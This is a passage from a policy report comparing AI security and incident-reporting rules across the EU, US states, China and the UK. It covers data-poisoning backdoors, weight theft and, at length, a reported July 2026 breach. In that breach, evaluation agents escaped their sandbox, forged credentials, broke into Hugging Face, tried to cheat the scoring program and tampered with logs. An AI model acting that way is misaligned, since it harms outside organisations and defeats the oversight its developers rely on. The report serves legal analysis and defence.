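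Companies benefit in practice because they can write one framework and use most of it in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the state template as the basis for a national standard, under the name "reverse federalism".

Critics can reply that legislators wrote down what the companies were already doing, and the legislatures come close to admitting it. California's legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers have already "voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, and the New York State Senate repeats the sentence. CSIS cites a comparison by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment between companies' own frameworks and the EU Code. This evidence fits equally well whether governments and companies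 reached the same sensible conclusions or companies set the terms.

The number of frameworks also makes the agreement look stronger than it is. The drafters of the six US state bills borrowed from one another, and companies wrote or helped negotiate two of the other three frameworks. CSIS itself suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed. Nearly identical text in three states is therefore closer to evidence of one decision than of three independent ones.

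The laws are still of some use despite that reply. The same findings describe some developers' disclosures as inconsistent or insufficient. A company that could once delete its framework when it became inconvenient now has to keep one, follow it and explain its changes. Companies also adopted some of the earlier practices because governments had pressed them to promise frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Illinois House went beyond the template by voting 110 to 0 for a bill with the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

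The critics are right on the more important point, that laws can agree on requiring a safety framework without agreeing on what makes one good enough. California lets the company decide, while the EU gives the Commission a say. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would build on the same template and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, states could lose the chance to try stricter rules before anyone knew whether the shared ones worked.

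## Comparing protection against theft, tampering and data extraction

Risk assessments before release mostly concern the harm a model could do to people. The rules on attacks against AI systems are spread across product safety law, frontier AI law, technical standards and ordinary cybersecurity law, which cover different organizations.

The matrix compares AI-specific rules on six attacks. "Specific" means a binding duty whose wording covers the attack or its type. "General" means a binding duty that could cover the attack without mentioning it, and "guidance" means text with no legal force of its own.

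| Attack | EU AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems) | EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code (systemic-risk models) | California, New York, Illinois (large frontier developers) | China (generative AI services) | UK code (most AI systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Specific: 15(5) | General: 55(1)(d). Guidance: Appendix 4.4 | Nothing | General: Interim Measures, Article 7. Guidance: standard's training-data rules | Guidance: principles 3 and 8 |
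| Adversarial inputs | Specific: 15(5) | General: 55(1)(a). Guidance: Measure 5.1 | Nothing | Guidance: standard's rule on monitoring inputs | Guidance: principle 2 |
| Prompt injection | General: 15(5) | General: 55(1)(a). Guidance: Measure 5.1 | Nothing | Guidance: standard's rule on monitoring inputs | Guidance: principle 2 |
| Model inversion | Specific: 15(5), as a confidentiality attack | General: 55(1)(d) | Nothing | Nothing | Guidance: principles 3 and 9 |
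| Model extraction | Specific: 15(5), as a confidentiality attack | General: 55(1)(d). Guidance: Appendix 4.3 | Nothing | Nothing | Guidance: principles 6 and 9 |
| Theft of weights | General: 15(1) | General: 55(1)(d). Guidance: Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | Specific: California § 22757.12(a)(7), New York § 1421(1), Illinois's section on frameworks | Guidance: standard's rule on separating training systems | Guidance: principle 5 |

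California's clause on weights is the only specific duty in the matrix that applies in December 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Article 15 starts to apply in December 2027, and Illinois's framework duty follows in January 2028.

The states get the higher mark on theft of weights because their duty is more specific, but the EU Code's requirements for developers are much stricter.

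### Article 15 and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", their providers also need measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list doesn't include prompt injection. Most of it dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, before chatbots were common. The general wording should still cover prompt injection, because someone who hides a command in a patient's referral letter is trying to alter the system's output.

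The words "where appropriate" leave the provider some choice. A company whose system runs offline inside one factory could reasonably skip defenses against people who query it thousands of times. But the article sets no test for when a defense is good enough.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output that an adversary causes from those that happen naturally, for instance because new data differs from the training data. A new scanner that produces brighter images could cause the same wrong diagnosis as an attacker who alters a few pixels, but Article 15 of the Act treats the first as a robustness problem and the second as a cybersecurity problem.

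This distinction now has a legal consequence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, added a rule for high-risk systems that are also subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but its provider still has to show that it can handle the brighter images.

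The Omnibus also delayed Article 15, which will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit or policing. It will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by the same date. The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

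Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless of when they went on the market. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where product safety laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products.

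The delay is easier to defend for requirements that depend on unfinished standards than for simple precautions, such as recording where training data came from, which a company can do without a European standard.

### Technical standards and general cybersecurity law

The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary. Software vendors that sell AI services usually count as developers under it. Vendors that run someone else's AI in their own infrastructure usually count as system operators, and only parts of the code apply to them. Under the code, developers should consider poisoning and model inversion when they work out how someone might attack their system. They should also limit how fast outsiders can query a model, which slows extraction, and record where public training data came from, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

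Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how different organizations can meet these provisions. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, intended from the start to turn the code into a global standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published it as TS 104 223 in April 2025 and later as a European standard, EN 304 223. It isn't a harmonized standard under the AI Act, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity. It could still become binding through contracts, for instance if a hospital buys only from suppliers that meet it.

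China's standard on generative AI security began as a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024 and became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare the security assessment that regulators expect before a public launch. It focuses more on training data than Western frontier laws do. Under the 2024 version, a provider must reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 percent of them must pass.

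These checks are a weak defense against poisoning. The data can pass even if 160 of the 4,000 sampled items fail. If an attacker has poisoned one item in every 1,000, the sample will contain about four poisoned items, and the data will pass even if the reviewers spot them all. They probably won't, because they are looking for content that China prohibits, and a poisoned item can look harmless.

General law fills some of the gaps in the matrix. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, cloud providers and other important organizations to manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from their suppliers. NIS2 doesn't list AI development as a sector, so it covers an AI developer only if the company also does something that is listed, such as running a cloud service. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation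 when the Omnibus took effect. EU and UK data protection law requires organizations to secure personal data, which gives some protection against model inversion when the training data is about people. Criminal law punishes people who break into computers but doesn't set a standard for how well a developer has to guard its model.

### How demanding the weight-security duties are

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), but doesn't define "adequate". *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory text (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), extends this protection to the model's entire life "if appropriate" and includes theft and accidental leaks among the threats to guard against.

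*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the EU Code's chapter on safety and security, is far more detailed. A company that signs it agrees to:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and encrypt the stored copies;
- restrict who and what can access the weights, and review these permissions at least every six months;
- run background checks on people who could reach the weights;
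- set up alerts for copying to devices that the company doesn't manage;
- isolate the model so that it can't copy itself out;
- check training data for signs of tampering.

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. It can also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

The Code exempts a model from all its security measures if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in an exempt model can still harm its users. The duty in Article 55 still applies to exempt models, but without the Code's detailed measures.

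Under the Code, each company sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it plans to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code therefore doesn't expressly require defenses against foreign intelligence services. The developer of the world's most capable model would struggle to justify not expecting them, but the Code initially leaves that judgment to the company.

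METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample document from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, requires at least level 3 on the think tank RAND's five-level security scale. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, while levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by the most capable states. The final Code doesn't require any level and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their defenses to.

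The three US state laws require a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A company would probably comply if it promised only basic measures, such as passwords and locked doors, and used them.

| Rules | Attackers to plan for | Choice of defenses | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Insiders, non-state outsiders and others the company expects | Listed measures or equivalents | Security reviews if internal expertise is inadequate; questions from the AI Office |
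| California and New York | Insiders and outsiders, with no minimum level of skill | Up to the company | None required |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Same as California and New York | Up to the company | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its framework |
| UK code | Those the company identifies | Proportionate protection | None required |

Even under the Code, an outsider may never test the defenses. The Code calls for independent security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company judges that first. The company describes its defenses to the AI Office in a report on the model, which it can redact only if national security law requires it. The report is normally due by release, but the AI Office can let a company acting in good faith submit it up to 15 business days late. The interim report the company files instead doesn't have to describe its security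 measures, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before officials learn how the company guards it.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the office about the model's cybersecurity. But evaluating a model only shows how it responds to inputs. It doesn't show who can enter the data center, so officials would have to rely mostly on documents to judge the defenses against theft.

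Publishing those documents is risky because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help a thief. That favors the EU's confidential reports over California's public frameworks, which companies can redact and no official has to read. On paper, the EU has the most demanding rules on theft of model weights, but the detailed rules are binding only to the extent that the Commission uses them to decide what counts as "adequate".

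### A poisoned dataset in a hospital

Suppose a German company trains a system to find tumors, using an open dataset of 200,000 chest scans. An attacker has added 500 scans of patients with tumors, each with a small mark in one corner and the label "healthy". The system learns that the mark means a healthy patient. It passes its accuracy tests, because the test scans don't have the mark, and a hospital buys it in March 2027. Anyone who can add the mark to a scan can hide a tumor from the system.

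Article 15 explicitly covers data poisoning, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Even after that date, the company can keep selling the same design without meeting the full requirements. If it discovers the poisoning and retrains the system on clean data, this might count as a significant design change and trigger those requirements. The exemption could therefore discourage the company from making the repair that patients need, although medical device law could still force it to act.

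The people who published the dataset probably have no obligations to the company. The AI Act requires suppliers of components to agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system comply, but the Omnibus keeps an exemption for free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The exemption is fair to volunteers who share data, but it leaves the company to do all the checking.

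In 2027, the main protection comes from general law. EU medical device rules already require manufacturers to manage information security risks in their software, and NIS2 requires the hospital to consider its suppliers. Neither specifically requires anyone to look for 500 bad scans among 200,000. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

The frontier laws do not apply here because the model is far below their thresholds. China's standard does not apply either, because it covers generative services and this system classifies scans. The UK code fits best because it would have the company record the dataset's source, but it is voluntary.

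From August 2028, an outside certification body will normally have to assess a device with a new design, including its compliance with Article 15, before the company can sell it. No law in the matrix requires an outsider to approve a frontier developer's security before it releases a model.

### A state-backed attempt to copy weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer at a frontier developer in California that also sells in the EU. The model has a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, so the weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 125 megabytes a second, the engineer could copy them during a single night shift, in about four and a half hours.

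The Code's measures would make this harder at several points. A background check might reveal the engineer's debts or contacts, and access limits might keep the engineer away from the weights. The Code also suggests limiting the rate of output from systems that can read the weights. At 1 megabyte a second, the copy would take about 23 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice. But an intelligence service could recruit a second engineer who can switch the limit off.

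California's attorney general could sue if the company's framework required two people to approve every copy and the company had ignored this rule, but there might be no breach if the framework didn't cover copying. Criminal law and export controls could apply to the engineer, but the officers who organized the theft would be safe from prosecution in their own country.

The case also shows a limit on what duties on developers can achieve. Gekker and colleagues conclude that AI companies face threats from states that no company can counter alone. They call on governments to share classified intelligence with developers, help vet staff and pay for security that companies can't justify commercially. No law in the matrix requires governments to do any of this. If companies had to withstand the best intelligence services without this help, they would probably give false assurances or move to places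 with weaker rules.

### Radanliev's criticism and cryptographic proposals

In the March 2025 review *Frontier AI regulation*, Radanliev compared national and international AI policies on attacks such as data poisoning and model inversion. Radanliev judged regulation "fragmented and reactive" and proposed cryptographic tools as part of the remedy.

The 2026 matrix supports describing the rules as "fragmented". A company that fine-tunes a frontier model for hospitals could have to comply with Article 15, medical device rules and data protection law, and depend on its supplier to comply with Article 55, yet still find no binding rule that mentions prompt injection. Some of this division is sensible because a hospital device and a frontier model have different owners and attackers, but the gaps between the rules are the larger problem.

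The review's term "reactive" is less accurate. Article 15, which the EU adopted in June 2024, nine months before the review appeared, requires defenses before anyone is harmed. The state laws also require developers to plan for theft in advance. The EU's failing was postponing its most specific duties after writing them early.

Homomorphic encryption, one of Radanliev's proposed tools, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In some versions, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

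Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

Three hospitals that found 3, 0 and 7 poisoned scans could each send an encrypted count to a regulator's server. The server would add the counts without seeing any hospital's figure, and whoever held the key would decrypt only the total, 10. This takes little computing power because it needs only addition.

Running a large model under encryption requires fully homomorphic encryption, which allows unlimited additions and multiplications. Radanliev acknowledges that this takes a lot of computing power. If it made a model 1,000 times slower, an answer that now takes 5 seconds would take 83 minutes. It could in principle protect weights, since a thief without the key would get only encrypted numbers. But it wouldn't stop poisoning, because bad training data corrupts a model even when the data is encrypted, and encryption would make that data harder to inspect. It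 also wouldn't stop model inversion by an ordinary customer, who receives decrypted answers.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that the model answering customers is the one an evaluator tested, without showing anyone the weights. That would be useful to the AI Office, which has no easy way to check. But a company can prove that it trained on a particular dataset even if the dataset is poisoned, and no proof of this kind can show that a guard checks badges. Radanliev also notes that these proofs need a lot of computing power and are hard to fit into existing compliance systems.

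Radanliev warns that criminals can use the same tools to hide, and suggests that regulators keep conditional oversight of sensitive encrypted systems. If that meant giving regulators a key, the key would become another target for the intelligence service in the example above.

Confidential computing is a more practical defense against theft for now. The weights stay inside a protected part of the chip while the model runs, so even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read them, and the model runs at close to normal speed. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among their security priorities, and the EU Code already calls for it "as appropriate". But the developer has to trust the chip's design, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware.

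## Testing incident-reporting rules on the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

Security duties apply before anything goes wrong. When defenses fail, officials often find out only if the developer tells them, so several laws require developers to report incidents. The July 2026 breach is a good test of these laws because it was serious and no human directed it, yet nobody died or was injured.

### The July breach and other incidents in 2026

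OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, and it confined the models to a test environment without direct internet access. The models got out and reached the internet. Without being told to attack another company, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

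*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that only OpenAI staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as a prototype that it never intended to release.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on July 16 and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team got an alert on July 19, traced the attack to the evaluation on July 20 and disclosed this on July 21. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks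 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports another alert on June 27, after which on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on July 30 that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) explains that a setup error had given the models live internet access although they had been told they were in a closed simulation. Meta disclosed a similar case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

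### Applying the state definition

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July and could have required a report. The other two don't take effect until January 2027. All three define a critical safety incident the same way, so the same analysis applies to each.

In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the definition with the facts public at the time. The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers deception by a model, but an incident must meet several conditions to qualify. The table adds facts that came out in August.

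| Category or condition | Result for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights, causing death or injury | Unmet |
| 2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Unmet |
| 3. Loss of control causes death or injury | Unmet, because nobody was hurt |
| 4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Disputed, but more likely than it looked in July |
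| 4. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | Disputed, probably met |
| 4. It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed, probably unmet |

The third category is the most surprising failure, because OpenAI plainly lost control of its models for days, but the law counts this only if somebody is injured. Under the first category, a developer likewise wouldn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was injured, however dangerous the model was.

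SB 53's whistleblower rules use a wider definition of "critical safety incident", under which a weights breach also counts if it causes property damage. But that definition only determines which employees get special protection, not what the company has to report.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might not have been deceptive but simply used every available means to solve the task, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Later reports make deception more likely. OpenAI's timeline includes agents forging administrator credentials on its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting answers they had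 got by cheating, and that they also tried to tamper with logs. The barriers around the test environment are "controls" and logs are a form of monitoring, though a scoring program isn't obviously a control.

Perversely, this condition also means that a developer that watches its models less closely may have less to report, because the models have less monitoring to subvert. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on this evaluation, so the agents had no need to deceive them.

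KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and they are supported by the law's text, which excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking on set tasks. Some of the earlier misconduct also took place during training, not in an evaluation.

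The exclusion fits an earlier case better. KQED describes how a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then built its own way to reach the wider internet. The exclusion covers the escape and the message, which the researcher had asked for, but probably not the internet access.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The breach involved two kinds of conduct in the legal definition: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach too far removed from harm on that scale, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that models are reaching a level that could allow real loss of control. The statute also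 doesn't specify a baseline for "increased" risk. If the baseline is what the company believed about its models the day before, a surprise this large arguably meets the test.

The whole analysis also assumes the models took more than 10^26 operations to train. That seems likely, but OpenAI's accounts of the breach don't include a figure.

Officials and commentators disagree about whether the breach met the legal thresholds for reporting. Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that none of the three laws would have required a report. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state also said the breach didn't meet SB 53's threshold. But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the California Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's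 incidents qualified. The state is probably right about SB 53's text, though the August evidence makes the case closer than Bailey suggests.

Anthropic's three incidents are easier to classify. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, and nothing in its account suggests that they deceived the company. The incidents therefore don't meet the first condition of the fourth category, even though they involved intrusions into the systems of three real organizations.

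New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature replaced in March 2026, came closer to covering such events. Under it, a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Neither had to involve deception.

### Applying the EU definition

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents had applied to developers of systemic-risk models since August 2025, although the Commission couldn't enforce it until August 2, 2026. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, which can be any of the following:

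- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach had neither of the first two results. The third is possible, because the agents obtained some private data and EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. It depends on whose data it was, which OpenAI's summary doesn't specify. Harm to property looks doubtful unless repairs were very expensive.

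The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer. It sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks. A company would struggle to argue that an intrusion that reached production servers in several regions wasn't such a breach. A signatory could argue that the Code can't extend the Act's definition, but it would then have to explain to the AI Office why it wasn't keeping its commitment.

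The harder issue is whether the Act covers an unreleased model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI described its main model as an internal research prototype, which closely matches this exclusion. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument that it did not have to report the incident.

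There are two answers to that argument. First, OpenAI described only the prototype as unreleased, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a prototype built from the same original training run as a released model might count as the released model. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale but doesn't say whether they share a training run.

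Foo (2026) quotes officials saying on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and published it on July 21, so it must have told the Commission within about a day. This doesn't show whether OpenAI thought the law required it to.

The Commission then wanted to know more. It sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported. In November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked:

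- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

It also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Four months after the breach, it still needed to ask how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the first briefings contained little detail.

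### When a report would have been due

The table assumes that OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on July 16, the day Hugging Face published its statement. The last column instead uses July 20, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

| Rule | Deadline | From July 16 | From July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | July 17 | July 21 |
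| EU Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | July 18 | July 22 |
| New York and Illinois, other incidents | 72 hours | July 19 | July 23 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 21 | July 25 |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | July 26 | July 30 |
| California, other incidents | 15 days | July 31 | August 4 |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | July 31 | August 4 |

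For this breach, the reporting deadlines would be five days in the EU, 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states once their laws take effect. If the reporting period had started on July 16, OpenAI's public statement on July 21 would have come ten days before California's deadline and two days after New York's. With the true start date of July 20, the statement would have met all the deadlines.

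The 24-hour rule doesn't apply to a breach like this one, because nobody's life was at risk. The other deadlines run from different points. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which could mean noticing the strange activity or realizing, perhaps weeks later, that it meets the legal definition. New York's law leaves less room for delay, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours. Illinois has the same test. The EU Code counts from when the company becomes aware that its model is involved, so the natural starting date is July 20.

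Reporting deadlines don't help if the early signs don't count as an incident. If the June 27 alert had triggered the deadlines, New York's rule would have required a report by June 30, 11 days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. California's would have required one by July 12, one day after. But on June 27 the agents were still misbehaving mainly inside OpenAI's own network, and no state law clearly covers that. For this kind of incident, a wider definition would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

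It's also unclear whose knowledge determines when a company discovered an incident. OpenAI reports that the people leading its response to a security incident on July 5 didn't know what another team had seen in late May. A company with poor internal communication could honestly claim a later discovery date than a well-run one.

### What the report contains and who sees it

A state report can be very short. California and New York require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate version from May, requires the first three in the report itself. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept the 72-hour deadline and sends reports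 to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

A developer could therefore comply with three sentences saying that its models broke into another company's servers on July 11 during an internal test, that the models deceived the developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk, and that the developer stopped the test. Officials would still not know how strong the test environment was, how long the models were outside it, whether there had been earlier warnings, or when the company planned to resume testing. Arnold and Llerena list all four among the questions a useful report should answer.

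| | California | New York | Illinois (May 2026 version) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Account of causes | Short statement | Short statement | Short statement | Chain of events at first, then a root cause analysis |
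| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Yearly anonymous summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 | Not part of the Code |

The first report under the EU Code also has to identify the model, the harm, the victims and the company's response. The later root cause analysis covers what the model produced and which safeguards failed. This is much closer to what OpenAI published voluntarily in August. The company disclosed, for example, that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. These figures, which a state report wouldn't have had to include, suggest that impossible tasks pushed the agents into riskier behavior, a lesson other developers can use.

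Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, so Hugging Face could have used it. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. An outside victim will also often not know that an AI developer's model was responsible.

All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The New York State Senate's version also allows the office to share summaries about internal use, while California lists only incident and whistleblower reports as shareable. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because the federal government is usually best placed to act on a national security threat and may need the information they leave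 out.

Secrecy is reasonable while other companies are still vulnerable to the same attack. But the laws also don't require the developer to tell the victim. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion, OpenAI could have reported it to California under SB 53 without telling Hugging Face, though data breach laws might still have applied.

Another gap could open if the federal government creates its own reporting rules. California can let developers comply by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send it a copy of the report at the same time.

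### Proposals to change the rules

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report theft of a model or loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn about risk from an event. Unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and security failures would all qualify. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but an event could qualify without it. The current test requires the developer to judge deception and future risk before it reports, even though the report is supposed to help officials judge them.

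They also want laws to focus on companies' internal models, which are often more capable than public ones and run with fewer safeguards. Regulators would be able to adjust the definitions as the technology changes and to investigate after an incident. The power to investigate seems especially important, since a reporting form can't cover every question. In the Hugging Face case, officials might have wanted to interview the staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27. Under METR's proposal, developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

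On August 21, OpenAI also called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity duties throughout development.

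This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach. It would also cover some near misses, because it includes conduct that "could" compromise information. But it's a narrow fix designed around one event, and it wouldn't cover the weeks when the agents broke rules only inside OpenAI's network, or a model that copied its own weights to a hidden server. It also concerns monitoring, and a developer that monitors its models doesn't necessarily tell anyone what it finds.

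Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who argues that wider duties would raise costs for smaller developers and give OpenAI a "moat" against competition. The worry is fair if legislators extend the rules to everyone who trains a model. It applies less to frontier developers, who may already spend around $100 million on computing power for one model and can presumably afford to monitor it.

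California legislator Bauer-Kahan responded in December 2026 by introducing Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The disclosure requirement would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. The lower threshold, which has attracted the most attention, might not have, since nobody was hurt. The bill can't move forward until the legislature returns in January.

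### The case for narrow triggers

There are good reasons not to make everything reportable. AI models misbehave constantly in tests, and Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, a small state office would receive thousands of reports and might overlook a serious incident. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early on, though they also want the state to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Reporting also takes time from staff who are trying to contain an attack.

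A broad reporting duty could make companies less careful. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to search its old test runs. A company that had to report whatever it found might not search, for fear of bad publicity. It might also avoid difficult tests or keep fewer records.

These objections apply much less to a rule that covers only actual break-ins than to one that covers every failure. If the law had required a report whenever a model gained unauthorized access to an outsider's systems, Anthropic would have filed three reports from more than 141,000 test runs. Three reports wouldn't overwhelm officials, who also wouldn't have to decide whether the model was deceptive or predict what it might do next year.

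The burden also depends on how much the first report has to contain. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a fuller report would interfere with the response, the company could send a simple notice first and add details once the incident is under control. Companies could combine and anonymize reports of less serious cases, so that the companies that look hardest for problems aren't punished for finding them. For near misses inside a developer's own network, a report every few months would probably be enough, as long as the law also sets a minimum standard for what the developer has to monitor.

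## Comparing the United States government, China and the United Kingdom

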